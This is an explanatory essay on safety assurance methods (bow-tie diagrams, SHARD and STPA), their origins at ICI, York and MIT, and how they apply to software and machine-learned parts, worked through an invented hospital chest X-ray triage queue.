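# Bow-tie diagrams, SHARD and STPA in the safety assurance of software and AI

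## The steps of safety assurance and the methods used in them

Safety assurance means finding out how a system could do harm, reducing the risk, and giving other people good grounds to accept the risk that remains. Engineers do it for aircraft, chemical plants, railways and medical devices, and now also for software and systems with machine-learned parts. In *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York, Pumfrey (1999) counted 110 published techniques for this work, many of them very similar.

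Analysts using SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) examine each flow of information in a software design for ways it could depart from what the designers intended. Those using STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) map who or what controls what, then look for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances. A bow-tie diagram shows the causes of one unwanted event on the left, its consequences on the right, and the controls in between.

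### The order of the work

Pumfrey describes a sequence of steps that runs alongside ordinary design, from the first list of hazards to the delivery of a safety case. Adding the system's working life brings the total to six steps. A loss is an outcome that engineers want to prevent, such as death, injury or damage. In most of safety engineering, a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss.

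1. Find the hazards. Teams rarely start from nothing. Most consult a list of hazards known from similar systems, as British Aerospace did with its aircraft, and add the few that the new design brings. They then rate each hazard by how bad the loss could be and how likely it is.
2. Find their causes. Analysts work backward from a hazard to what could produce it, or forward from a possible fault to its effects. They also look for a common cause: one condition that defeats several protections, or that both starts the trouble and disables the protection against it. Pumfrey's example is a hydraulic leak in an aircraft wing that puts a control surface out of action and also knocks out the sensor reporting the surface's position.
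3. Choose controls. The best option is to remove the hazard altogether. Failing that, engineers make it less likely or less harmful, then add warnings, and rely on written procedures last. Under the British principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), they go on until the cost of a further reduction would be out of proportion to the gain.
4. Check the controls. Analysts gather evidence that the finished design meets its safety requirements, often by combining the failure rates of components into a figure for the whole.
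5. Argue that the result is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers can draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which grew out of Tim Kelly's work at York and has symbols for claims, strategies, context and evidence.
6. Watch the system in use. Every safety case rests on assumptions, and assumptions go out of date. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, recounts what happened at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. Tests had once shown that a catalyst would not react with ethylbenzene. The catalyst's composition changed over the years, nobody repeated the tests, and in 2014 a reactor exploded during a restart.

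In practice the steps overlap. A control can introduce new hazards, which sends the team back to the beginning, so engineers keep a hazard log, a running record of hazards, causes, severity and controls. Jumping ahead to the argument can do much more harm than going back. Leveson cites the official review of the 2006 crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan, which found that the people assuring the aircraft had concentrated on showing that it was safe when they should have been looking for features that might make it unsafe.

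### Where the methods came from

Most of the standard tools are 50 to 70 years old, according to Leveson. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each component can fail and work out how each failure would affect the system. A fault tree starts from one unwanted event and branches down through the combinations of failures and conditions that could cause it. An event tree starts from one event and works forward through the success or failure of each protection to the possible outcomes.

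Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company, developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the mid-1960s. About six people go through the drawing of a plant pipe by pipe, using guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to imagine how each flow could go wrong, why, and with what result. ICI's engineers thought highly of the method. In *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues*, a history for the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), former staff recall buying a design for a polypropylene plant in 1977, spending about a year on its HAZOP, and starting the plant up without process trouble. They recall that an American firm bought the same design, skipped the study and started up 18 months late. This account is one side's memory of one plant.

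SHARD is HAZOP adapted to software. In the mid-1990s the UK Ministry of Defence published a draft standard that named HAZOP as a method it could require on defence programmes, but there was no adequate guidance on applying HAZOP to computers. Pumfrey and colleagues at York did most of their work on SHARD between 1994 and 1996, through four main case studies. They kept HAZOP's way of working but took their guide words from research on how computer systems fail: an output can be missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. Fitting the analysis into the way engineers already worked turned out to be harder than such technical details, which Pumfrey had expected to be the hard part.

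Bow ties also began at ICI, where David Gill worked in the Mond Division. One colleague remembers Gill presenting the idea on a hazard analysis course in 1975, and Gill's paper on it went into the 1979 edition of the course notes. Many later accounts, including *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams*, place the 1979 course at the University of Queensland. The IChemE history, which is more likely to be right, says the notes were ICI's own and Queensland staff received them only in 2007.

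The diagram stayed obscure until after the Piper Alpha oil platform burned in the North Sea in 1988. The public inquiry found that operators understood too little about their hazards. Shell was funding safety research at the universities of Leiden and Manchester at the time. Gill and a colleague taught the ICI course to Shell staff in the Netherlands in 1991, and the colleague recalls that none of the staff had seen a bow-tie diagram before. Shell became the first large company to adopt the method, and many others had followed by the end of the 1990s.

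Nancy Leveson, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), based STPA on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, a loss happens when the people and machines in charge of a process do not keep it within safe limits, whether or not anything has broken. Engineers who use older methods tend to picture an accident as a chain of failures, each triggering the next. Most newcomers to STPA work from the handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018). Aviation, defence and car companies use STPA widely, while the process industries have mostly stayed with HAZOP.

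### Which step each method serves

SHARD should be used early, while designers can still change the design. Its users look for dangerous behaviour in a proposed design and turn what they find into safety requirements, so it covers the steps of finding causes and choosing controls. STPA starts at an earlier step, in which its users agree which losses matter and which hazards could lead to them. They then identify the causes and the constraints that the design must enforce. They can do this before a detailed design exists.

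Bow-tie analysis comes after hazard identification. *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, the handbook of the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and the Energy Institute (EI), states that it is "not a methodology for identification of hazards". A team first uses other methods, such as HAZOP, to uncover unknown ways a complex system can go wrong, and then draws a bow tie to show the barriers (controls, or groups of controls) against those it has found. Pilkington argues that hazard studies tend to go unused once a plant is built, and that a bow tie puts their results into a form staff can use day to day. Bow ties are therefore useful for choosing and checking controls, and above all for monitoring them in use.

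The 2009 edition of the international standard on risk assessment techniques, reproduced in Standards Malaysia's *MS IEC/ISO 31010:2011* (2011), makes much the same point in a table that rates 31 techniques for each stage of risk assessment. For identifying risks, it rates HAZOP and FMEA "strongly applicable", fault trees and event trees "applicable", and bow ties "not applicable". IEC (2019) has since replaced that edition, so the ratings reflect an older consensus. The table also rates bow ties as strongly applicable to estimating probability, which is odd because CCPS and EI describe the diagrams as qualitative.

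The UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram* warns that the technique offers no framework for judging whether the chosen safeguards are sufficient. If a bow tie shows four barriers in a row, for example, someone still has to work out whether four are enough. Safety engineers also disagree over whether the finished diagram counts as a safety argument.

### Two meanings of "hazard"

Engineers find the word "hazard" difficult even when they aren't using bow-tie diagrams. Pumfrey describes a training exercise about a level crossing in which most participants first named "collision of train and road vehicle" as a hazard. But a collision is already harm, and the hazard is the situation before it, such as a car on the crossing when it should not be there. A risky activity is not always a hazard in this sense either. Pumfrey observes that most people accept the risk of driving and would call it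 hazardous only when the car skids.

Leveson and Thomas make the same distinction. They define a hazard in STPA as a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions and that engineers want to prevent. "Aircraft in flight" is therefore not a hazard, because aircraft are built to fly.

*Towards a Rigorous Basis for Specific Operations Risk Assessment of UAS*, by Denney, Pai and Johnson, defines a bow tie's hazard as a normal and often desirable part of operations, such as flying unmanned aircraft near an airport. The top event is the loss of control over that hazard, which in this example means a drone comes too close to another aircraft. Leveson and Thomas list almost the same event, aircraft violating minimum separation, as an example of a hazard.

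| What happens | Bow tie | STPA | SHARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones fly near an airport | Hazard | Normal operation | Normal operation |
| A drone comes too close to another aircraft | Top event | Hazard | Hazard |
| The two collide and people die | Consequence | Loss | Loss (Pumfrey writes "accident") |
| The drone strays off course | Threat | Unsafe control action, or part of a loss scenario | Deviation, or the cause of one |
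| Radio interference weakens the system that warns of other aircraft | Degradation factor | Part of a loss scenario | Cause of a deviation |

The terms in the lower rows match only roughly. A threat is anything that could cause the top event. An unsafe control action is narrower. It is a command that leads to a hazard if given or withheld in a particular context. A loss scenario explains why an unsafe control action would occur, or why a safe command would not take effect. A deviation is a departure from the designers' intent that an analyst finds with a guide word.

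Much of the confusion over whether a bow tie "finds hazards" arises because bow ties and STPA use the word "hazard" differently. In a bow tie, the box marked "hazard" holds an activity that everyone already knew about, so filling it in reveals nothing new. The top event is what an STPA analyst would call a hazard, and one of its threats may be new to the team. But the bow tie has no search procedure, so nothing prompts a team to look for a threat it has missed, and the finished diagram looks just as complete without it.

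### Why software and machine-learned parts strain the older methods

FMEA and fault trees suit parts that break or wear out. An analyst can list the ways a valve fails, look up how often each one happens and combine the figures. Software does not wear out, and Leveson argues that it mostly causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe.

Leveson and Thomas give the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The spacecraft had to shut off its descent engines as soon as it touched down, and it used sensors on its legs to detect the landing. The software requirements did not mention that these sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. The usual explanation of the loss is that the software treated such a signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres up. Protective equipment can also do harm while working as designed. At Moerdijk, an automatic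 system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as intended, but this trapped the gas that was building up in the reactor. No physical safety device had failed before the vessels burst.

Older figures also suggest that physical failures cause a small share of computer-related deaths. Pumfrey cites a 1994 survey by Donald MacKenzie, who put the number of deaths in computer-related incidents up to the end of 1992 at 1,100, give or take 1,000. MacKenzie attributed about 4% of them to physical failures of computers, 3% to software failures and 92% to the way people and computers worked together. He warned that the data were too poor for firm statistics, but the gap between 4% and 92% is very wide.

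The definition of failure partly determines how much this damages the older methods. Pumfrey reports that many American engineers measure failure against the specification, and by that definition the lander's software did not fail. He measures it against what people intended, so the software did fail, because nobody intended the engines to stop at 40 metres. HAZOP and SHARD use this broader definition. A team that applied the guide word "early" to the engine shut-off command might well have found the problem, if someone present knew about the leg sensors.

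Leveson writes that no attempt to extend the traditional techniques to software has succeeded in practice, while Pumfrey claims success for SHARD based on industrial trials. Both have a stake in the methods they are judging. CCPS and EI reject the criticism that a bow tie commits its users to a simple chain of failures, and see no reason why they could not build one on a STAMP analysis.

Machine-learned parts add to the difficulty because developers train them on examples, without a written requirement that defines a wrong output for each possible input. A model that does badly on a kind of case that was rare in its training data is still running as built. Testing gives an error rate, but only for cases like those in the test. Leveson expects AI to make things harder for human operators too, who already make mistakes because they are confused about what the automation is doing.

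### An invented example: the chest X-ray queue

A hypothetical hospital takes more chest X-rays than its radiologists can read straight away, and it wants them to see the urgent ones first. A machine-learned model scores each new image for urgency. Queue software then sorts the waiting images from highest score to lowest, putting the older image first when two scores are equal.

A radiologist opens the image at the top of the queue, reads it and sends a report to the doctor who asked for the X-ray. The radiologist can see every score and open any image out of turn. The model makes no diagnosis, and an image leaves the queue only when a radiologist has read it. The loss the hospital wants to prevent is harm to a patient because a radiologist read an urgent image too late.

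## Finding hazards with SHARD

In the X-ray queue, the model sends the queue software one number for each image. An analyst using SHARD would start with how that number could go wrong, then look at the model and the queue software. HAZOP teams usually work in the same order, studying what flows through the pipes before the pumps and vessels that the pipes connect.

### From chemicals to information

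Pumfrey's research began with an informal survey of companies, mainly makers of aircraft electronics and railway signalling. On many projects, the companies identified the hazards of the whole system thoroughly but could not derive software requirements from them early enough. HAZOP did a similar job for chemical plants by studying flows, and this approach seemed to have advantages for software too. Designers often decide how components will exchange information before deciding how each component will work internally, so an analysis of flows can start sooner. It is also easier to specify what a flow should do than what a component should do, and a flow can fail in fewer ways.

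HAZOP's guide words were harder to apply to software. "More pressure" has an obvious meaning in a pipe, but it was unclear what "more" should mean for a message between two programs. Pumfrey based his own guide words on a classification by Bondavalli and Simoncini, who treated each output as a service, meaning a particular value delivered at a particular time. Their scheme had no term for an unwanted output, so he added "commission".

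The analysts need a drawing of the design that shows every flow of information and where each one starts and ends. For each flow, they must also know what the data mean, how often the source sends them, how much delay is acceptable, and whether the receiver waits for new data. A receiver that waits will stop if a message is missing, while one that reads the latest value in a store will carry on with old data and may give no sign that anything is wrong. The analysts should also know how the system is meant to behave during start-up, shutdown, maintenance and recovery from errors.

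### The procedure

Pumfrey sets out ten steps. Analysts begin with a drawing of the system as a whole and move on to more detailed drawings later.

1. Understand the design. The designers talk the analysts through the drawing, and everyone reviews the hazards and safety requirements already known.
2. Pick one flow. If a flow carries several items that the receiver uses for different purposes, analyse each item separately.
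3. Write down what the flow should do.
4. Check that this intended behaviour is itself safe. The specification may be wrong.
5. Apply a guide word and record every deviation it suggests. If the word makes no sense for this flow, record that too.
6. Look for plausible causes of each deviation.
7. Work out its effects. For an output, these are hazards of the whole system. For an internal flow, they are usually deviations in the next flow along.
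8. Note how the design already detects the deviation, protects against it or limits its effects.
9. Decide whether the design is acceptable. A deviation calls for action if it has a plausible cause and a hazardous effect that the existing protection does not deal with. The recommendation may be a design change or, if the analysts know too little to judge, further investigation.
10. After covering every guide word and every flow, write a summary of the findings.

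The results go into a table with at least six columns: guide word, deviation, possible causes, effects, detection and protection, and justification or design recommendations. The last column matters even when nothing needs to change, because it records for later readers why the analysts accepted the design.

| Guide word | Meaning | Variants to try |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The information never arrives | All or part of a message; one message, several in a row, or every third one |
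| Commission | Information arrives when none should | A repeat of a real message, or a completely spurious one |
| Early | It arrives too soon | Too soon by the clock, or before some other event |
| Late | It arrives too late | Too late by the clock, or after some other event |
| Value | It arrives with the wrong content | Depends on the application |

The guide words overlap. A record that arrives with one field missing could count as "omission" or "value", and either is fine if the team is consistent. Analysts should also avoid correcting the design as they go. In a study of a computer-assisted braking system, Pumfrey and a colleague recommended changes and then continued as if the designers had already made them, so their analysis matched no version of the design.

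That study took about 300 hours and covered 73 deviations on nine main flows, though the two analysts had to repeat much of the work as the design changed. In an earlier study of an aircraft's test and maintenance system, a team of five analysed only seven flows in two days. Pumfrey concluded that a full team is worthwhile only for the high-level design. Two people who can consult others when questions arise are better for the detailed work, while someone working alone tends to run out of ideas.

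The evidence that SHARD finds real problems is encouraging but limited. For those seven flows, the aircraft team found every safety-related failure listed in an earlier analysis, and confirmed a suspected hazard that the earlier analysis had not described. However, some people had worked on both analyses. In a later trial at British Aerospace Airbus, SHARD revealed a problem the project team had discovered only in rig testing, and the analysis cost less than a twenty-fifth of the redevelopment that followed. Pumfrey warns that this one discovery distorts the figure. When he finished the thesis, two companies had provisionally recommended SHARD for their safety processes, but he did not count any live project as having properly used it.

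### Errors that a receiver cannot detect

The first version of SHARD had six guide words, because Pumfrey split "value" into errors that the receiver can detect and errors that it cannot. The aircraft team found this confusing because they could not always tell whether "detectable" meant that someone could devise a check or that the design already had one. The braking study revealed another problem, which was that a missing or late message can also be detectable or undetectable. Pumfrey therefore merged the two guide words into one and moved the question of detectability to the "detection and protection" column. For every deviation that could cause a hazard, analysts now ask whether any check could detect it, and then whether the design has a suitable one.

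The old distinction is still useful for machine-learned models. If urgency scores run from 0 to 1, the queue software can reject a score of 7, but it can't identify 0.2 as wrong for an image that deserved 0.9, because many images rightly score 0.2. A radiologist might see the error at once on opening the image, but the low score delays that review. Analysts should therefore record who could detect an error and whether they could do so in time. It is safer to give implausible and plausible errors a row each, because with a single row for "value", analysts can easily write "add a range check" and overlook the plausible errors.

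### Working backwards from the output

Software can do harm only through its outputs, so Pumfrey has analysts study the outputs first and the inputs last. If no deviation in an output is hazardous, analysts need to do little more than note this for the flows that feed only that output. Ministry of Defence guidance from the same period recommended working forward from the inputs. Analysts who do that must trace every deviation through to the outputs to learn whether it is hazardous.

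In the X-ray queue, the output is the ordered list on the radiologist's screen, and the deviation to worry about is an urgent image too far down. The score and the arrival time, which the software uses to sort the list, are one step back. The image that the hospital's scanner sends to the model is another step back. When the analysts reach the score, they record that a low value puts an urgent image too far down the list. They have already marked that deviation as hazardous, so they don't have to trace the low value to a harmed patient.

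A deviation can change from one kind to another as it passes through the system. If an image never reaches the model, the model produces no score. If the queue software then replaces the missing score with a zero, the omission becomes a wrong value that looks normal.

To find causes, Pumfrey adapted a fault-tree rule that sorts them into three groups. Primary causes lie in the flow itself, such as a broken link or a fault in the program that produces the data. Secondary causes lie elsewhere, such as a bad input or failing hardware. Command causes occur when the source of the data works properly but receives the wrong instruction or runs at the wrong time. A score could be too low because the model had learned something false (primary), because the image was underexposed (secondary), or because a setting had selected a model meant for a different scanner (command).

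The learned error does not fit this scheme well. Pumfrey expected primary causes in software to be faults of design or coding. A learned error may come from the training data, which do not appear on a drawing of the running system, so an analyst may be able to trace the low score back to the model but no further.

### The urgency score under all five guide words

The table below applies the guide words to the flow from the model to the queue software. It assumes that each image should get one score, between 0 and 1, within a minute of arriving.

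| Guide word | Deviation | Possible causes | Effects | Detection and protection | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | No score arrives | Model's server is down; model cannot open the file | Urgent image may go to the bottom of the list or never appear on it | Software could notice the gap, but has no check | List unscored images first and mark them |
| Commission | A second score arrives for the same image | Model restarts and scores old images again | Urgent image may drop down the list | Software could notice the repeat, but has no check | Keep the higher score and log the other |
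| Early | Score arrives before the image has joined the queue | Image takes a slower route than the score | Software may discard the score, leaving the image without one | Software could notice the mismatch, but has no check | Hold the score until the image arrives |
| Late | Score arrives after more than a minute | Many images arrive at once | Urgent image waits without a score | Software could time the delay, but has no check | After a minute, treat the image as unscored |
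| Value (implausible) | Score is 7 | Model and queue software use different scales | Software puts the image in the wrong place | A range check would work, but there is none | Reject the score and treat the image as unscored |
| Value (plausible) | Score is 0.2 and should be 0.9 | Training data held few similar cases; image is poor; software attaches another patient's score | Urgent image waits behind less urgent ones | Software cannot tell; radiologist can open any image but has no reason to pick this one | Set a maximum wait for every image, whatever its score |

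The first row shows that the design doesn't specify where an image without a score should go in the list, which determines whether a server failure is a nuisance or a danger. If the hospital fixed this by putting unscored images at the top, a long outage would push down urgent images that already had scores. The hospital would need a separate rule for outages, and the analysts would have to go over the changed design again.

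Simple software checks deal with most of the other rows. A plausible but wrong score is much harder to deal with. A maximum wait limits the delay but does not correct the error, and a four-hour limit would not help a patient who needed treatment within one hour. The hospital could also compare scores with the radiologists' reports afterwards. This would show which kinds of image the model gets wrong, but too late for the first patients affected.

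### SHARD and HAZOP meet machine learning

*A Framework for Assurance of Medication Safety using Machine Learning* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) uses machine learning to check a SHARD analysis of a hospital's process for giving drugs, which had no AI in it. Some patients take beta-blockers, which slow the heart, before chest surgery. If staff do not restart the drug afterwards, the patient is more likely to develop atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Restarting it can be difficult because a patient who has just had their oesophagus removed cannot swallow tablets, and some common beta-blockers have no injectable form.

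The team drew the decisions of doctors, pharmacists and nurses as a flowchart and applied the guide words. They found five hazards: no beta-blocker, an unnecessary one, the wrong one, too little and too much. They tested the first hazard against records of 7,202 hospital encounters in the United States. They used the records to build a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors are statistically linked and how strongly. For patients who had taken beta-blockers before chest surgery, the network's estimated chance of atrial fibrillation was 60% without the drug after surgery and 49% with it. Low blood pressure cut the chance of getting the drug from 45% to 24%, which supported one of the causes in the SHARD table.

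These figures do not show how much harm the omission causes. Staff chose who received the drug, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and some patients may have had atrial fibrillation before surgery. The network also predicted individual cases poorly, identifying only 6% of the patients in the test data who had the condition.

The SHARD table also suggested that an epidural, a form of pain relief given near the spine, could lower blood pressure and so lead nurses to withhold the drug. The network showed no direct link between epidurals and low blood pressure. Jia and colleagues then used process mining, which reconstructs the order of events from time-stamped records, on 141 epidural cases. Low blood pressure directly followed the epidural in 88 of them. But none of these patients had both taken beta-blockers beforehand and had chest surgery, as the patients in the hazard would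 have. The team called for more data on such patients but left epidurals out of their safety argument. Hospital data can strengthen a row of a SHARD table, but leaving this cause out seems premature because the records had no relevant cases to test it.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) addresses hazards caused by how developers build a model. Its method, HILLS, adapts HAZOP and does not use SHARD's set of guide words. Analysts work at three levels: the whole system, the development of the model, and the model's internal layers. The paper's example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object-detection model to find its dock. At the system level, the guide word "no" covers missing camera data, which could send the vehicle off course. An acoustic guidance system could serve as a backup. At the development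 level, the new guide word "wrong" covers incorrect labels on the training images, which could make the model inaccurate. The other new guide words are "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (an attacker has altered the data) and "incapable" (some data cannot be labelled).

The development level is the most useful addition. In the X-ray example, it would include the step in which people labelled past images as urgent or not, and "wrong label" would give the analysts a cause for the plausible low score that they could not get from the flow drawing. The level inside the model is less convincing because its remedies, which include adding layers and choosing a suitable learning rate, are general advice on building models with no clear tie to a particular hazard. Qi and colleagues concede that experts may choose different guide words for the same cause, and their way of linking the levels works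 only when the words match. They did not test whether HILLS finds more than ordinary HAZOP, and they named STPA as the next method to explore.

In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) returned to Pumfrey's five guide words and redefined them for a robot that senses, decides and moves, so that "value" covers excessive force as well as wrong data. They added STPA to study mistakes by the people using the robot. For steps that were only decisions, they dropped "early" and "late", reasoning that a mistimed decision would appear as a wrong or missing one. Jia and colleagues had also included timing in their hazards of too much and too little drug. Dropping separate timing guide words would be a mistake for the X-ray queue, where the harm to patients comes from delay.

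### How a SHARD analysis goes wrong

Analysts apply guide words only to the flows shown in the drawing. If a doctor can telephone to ask for an urgent reading, but the drawing shows only the software, the analysts will never ask what happens when nobody answers. Misleading drawings also cause trouble. In the aircraft study, the designers had split single processes into several boxes to get around a limit in their drawing tool, and the team learned almost nothing from analysing those boxes. The braking system, which had three processors exchanging messages, showed that analysts also need to consider the hardware and operating system, which Pumfrey had at first assumed they could leave to others. The finished system must also match the drawing for the analysis to be useful.

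How well the guide words work also depends on who uses them. Pumfrey first gave them precise meanings for each type of data, such as "stuck at 0" for a yes-or-no signal. The aircraft team spent much of their time revising the list and said they would have preferred the plain words, which left more room for ideas. Some of them also knew the system so well that they struggled to look at it afresh. In a study of missile launchers on a frigate, engineers treated deviations as real simply because a guide word had suggested them. Pumfrey responded by separating the deviations that analysts think of from those that can actually happen. The two sets overlap only partly, so even a completed table will almost certainly omit some deviations that can happen.

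Some hazards do not show up in any single flow. The frigate's two launchers exchanged messages to avoid firing at the same time, and the analysts had to consider whole sequences of missing and unwanted messages. In the X-ray queue, an image with a middling score could wait all day because higher-scoring images kept arriving, even if every score was correct and on time. A team might notice this when it checks whether the intended behaviour is safe, if someone thinks of a busy day, but the guide words would not prompt it. They also would not reveal that a radiologist had stopped looking further down the list because the images at the top had always been the right ones to read first.

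## Finding hazards with STPA

Analysts can use STPA to find dangers that arise without a wrong or late message, such as a radiologist no longer looking at the bottom of the list. They begin with the people and machines in charge. They ask who has to make sure that no patient waits too long, what that person can do about it, and how that person would find out that something was wrong.

### Safety as a control problem

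In STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, safety means keeping a system within limits, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. Leveson and Thomas call these limits constraints and whatever enforces them a controller. A controller can be a person, a computer, a management team or a regulator. It gives commands to the process it controls and receives feedback about what the process is doing. It also has a process model, which is its picture of the state the process is in. This model consists of beliefs if the controller is a person, or of stored values, such as a variable that records whether an aircraft has landed, if it is a computer.

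Many accidents happen because a controller's process model does not match reality. Feedback may be missing, late or false, or the controller may misread it. The controller may then give a command that would suit the situation in the model but is dangerous in the real one. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches on its wheels did not register its weight. The thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway, stayed locked, as they should in flight. The pilots expected the reversers to work as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner, which instead drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment.

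The explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant involved more controllers and more false beliefs. According to Leveson, staff were restarting the plant after a short stop to replace the catalyst, and the procedure was to warm the reactor with ethylbenzene. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst, giving off heat and gas. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hotspots that formed. The automatic system then closed the outlet to the flare, as designed, which trapped the gas. The warming continued, the reaction produced more gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices to control.

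The operators had manual trip switches but did not use them, and they even added heat. Leveson explains this by what they knew at the time. They expected alarms and swings in pressure during a start-up. No display showed how fast the temperature was rising, and they thought the reactor was warming too slowly. Engineers had configured the control system for normal running, so it gave little help with a start-up and did not stop the process when temperature and pressure climbed. The work instructions left out the nitrogen flow because both designers and operators thought it was not critical. Operators who lacked the necessary experience had written those instructions, and no safety specialist had reviewed them. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, although the changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell sites.

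STPA should produce requirements such as a display of the rate of temperature rise, an automatic stop, or a rule that someone must repeat the tests whenever the catalyst changes. Any of these might have prevented this explosion, whereas more reliable valves would not have. However, Leveson was working backward from an official accident report. An STPA team at Moerdijk before 2014 would have worked with people who all thought a runaway reaction was impossible, and might have believed them. Better evidence that STPA can find such flaws in advance comes from a comparison with HAZOP at a fertiliser plant, in which only the STPA team anticipated the causes of a real incident.

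### The four steps

The handbook by Leveson and Thomas divides the work into four steps and uses an aircraft's automatic brakes as its main example.

Analysts first define the purpose of the analysis. They ask everyone with a stake in the system which losses they could not accept, such as injury, a failed mission or leaked information. Next they draw a boundary around the parts that the designers can influence and list the hazards within it. At a nuclear power station, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, but the wind direction is not, because no engineer can change it. A hazard should describe the state of the whole system, so "brake failure" does not qualify. A list of more than about seven to ten hazards is usually too detailed.

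Reversing a hazard gives a constraint. If the hazard is that two aircraft fly too close together, the constraint is that they must keep a minimum distance apart. Analysts should also write a constraint for when prevention fails, such as a requirement to detect that the aircraft are too close and keep them from colliding. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives both kinds of constraint for advanced AI. One of its constraints is that the safeguards must always match or exceed the abilities and autonomy of the AI model in use. If the safeguards fall short, the system must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model.

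The second step is to draw the control structure. Controllers with more authority go higher on the page, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. Analysts should not assume that a command will be followed just because an arrow shows that it can be sent. They assign each controller responsibilities, work out what information it needs to carry them out, and check that some feedback provides that information. For example, the brake unit has to pulse the brakes when the aircraft skids, so it needs feedback, such as wheel speed measurements, to detect the skid. The drawing alone sometimes reveals a controller that has to make a decision without the information it needs.

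In the third step, analysts take each command and ask how it could lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities:

- The controller does not give the command.
- The controller gives it when it should not, or gives too much, too little or the wrong kind.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long. This applies only to commands that continue over time, such as braking.

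A full description of an unsafe control action includes the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. The context matters most, because designers wouldn't include a command that was dangerous in every context. Braking, for example, is safe after landing but dangerous during take-off. Analysts should describe the real situation in this step and leave the controller's mistaken beliefs about it for the next. They should also keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a backup exists, because the backup might not work. Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, but analysts still have to think of the contexts themselves.

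The last step is to write loss scenarios. A controller that acts unsafely may have broken down, followed a bad rule, received a bad command from a higher-level controller or had a false process model. A safe command may also have no effect, as when the brakes work but the wheels slide on a wet runway. If security matters, analysts also ask whether an attacker could fake the feedback or block the command.

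The table below follows the brake example from hazard to scenario. Each row yields a requirement. Analysts record the hazard behind each requirement so that engineers who later want to drop it can see what it protects against.

| Step | Finding | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | An aircraft on the ground comes too close to other objects | Aircraft must keep a safe distance from objects on the ground |
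| Control structure | The brake unit must respond to skids | The brake unit must receive wheel speeds |
| Unsafe control action | The brake unit does not brake after landing | The brake unit must brake within a set time of touchdown |
| Loss scenario | The anti-skid function briefly stops the wheels, and the brake unit registers that the aircraft has stopped | The brake unit must not treat a momentary zero as a stop |

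### The X-ray queue

The loss to prevent is harm to a patient from a late reading. The hazard is that an urgent image stays unread for longer than the patient can safely wait. Reversing the hazard gives the requirement that a radiologist must read every urgent image within that time. If an image is overdue, the hospital must notice and get someone to read it.

Hospital managers are at the top of the control structure. They decide how many radiologists work each shift and set the rules for using the tool, and their feedback is a monthly report on waiting times. Below them, the radiologists control the queue of waiting images by deciding which image to read next and when to stop. Their feedback is the ordered list, the scores and what they see in the images they open. The model and the queue software are beside the radiologists because the order of the list is only advice. If managers required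 radiologists always to read from the top of the list, the software would in effect be giving the radiologists commands and would belong above them.

This drawing already shows a weakness. Before opening an image, radiologists know only its score and how long it has waited, and the score comes from the tool whose mistakes they are supposed to catch.

The radiologists' main control action is reading through the queue. It continues over time, so all four types apply.

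| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No radiologist reads the queue at night while an urgent image is waiting | A radiologist must be available whenever urgent images can arrive |
| Given when it should not be | A radiologist reads strictly in order of score when an urgent image has a low score | Radiologists must not rely on the score alone |
| Too late | A radiologist starts reading after an urgent image has passed its safe wait | A radiologist must start within a set time of an image's arrival |
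| Stopped too soon | A radiologist stops at the end of a shift while an urgent image is still waiting | Radiologists must not stop while an urgent image is waiting |

Nobody could obey the last constraint as written, because radiologists cannot tell which unread images are urgent. To write a usable requirement, the analysts have to work out why someone would stop early.

Suppose tests show the model gives a low score to 2 in every 100 urgent images. The hospital accepts this because its radiologists will read every image the same day. For the first few months they do, and the low-ranked images are nearly always normal. Then, on busy days, they start leaving the bottom of the list for the next shift, trusting the tool to have caught anything urgent. One evening, the image of a patient with a collapsed lung gets a score of 0.2 and waits until morning.

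Nothing in this scenario has failed to meet the specification. The model makes no more errors than the hospital accepted, the software sorts the list correctly, and no rule forbids leaving images for the next shift. The radiologists were relying on the model, whose errors the hospital expected them to catch.

The feedback does nothing to correct either belief. By the time a colleague opens the image the next morning, the radiologist who left it has gone home and may never hear that it was urgent. The managers see shorter waits for high-scoring images and conclude that the tool is a success. Reminding radiologists to be careful would be a weak remedy, since everything they see tells them that they are being careful enough. The scenario points to stronger requirements:

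- Before a shift ends, a radiologist must read every image older than a set limit or hand it over to a named colleague.
- The hospital must tell radiologists each week which low-scoring images turned out to be urgent and how long they had waited.
- The queue software must place a few randomly chosen low-scoring images near the top of the list, so that radiologists go on checking the model's work.
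- Managers must reconsider the accepted error rate if the number of images left overnight rises.

The SHARD analysis also led to a maximum wait, but not to the other three requirements.

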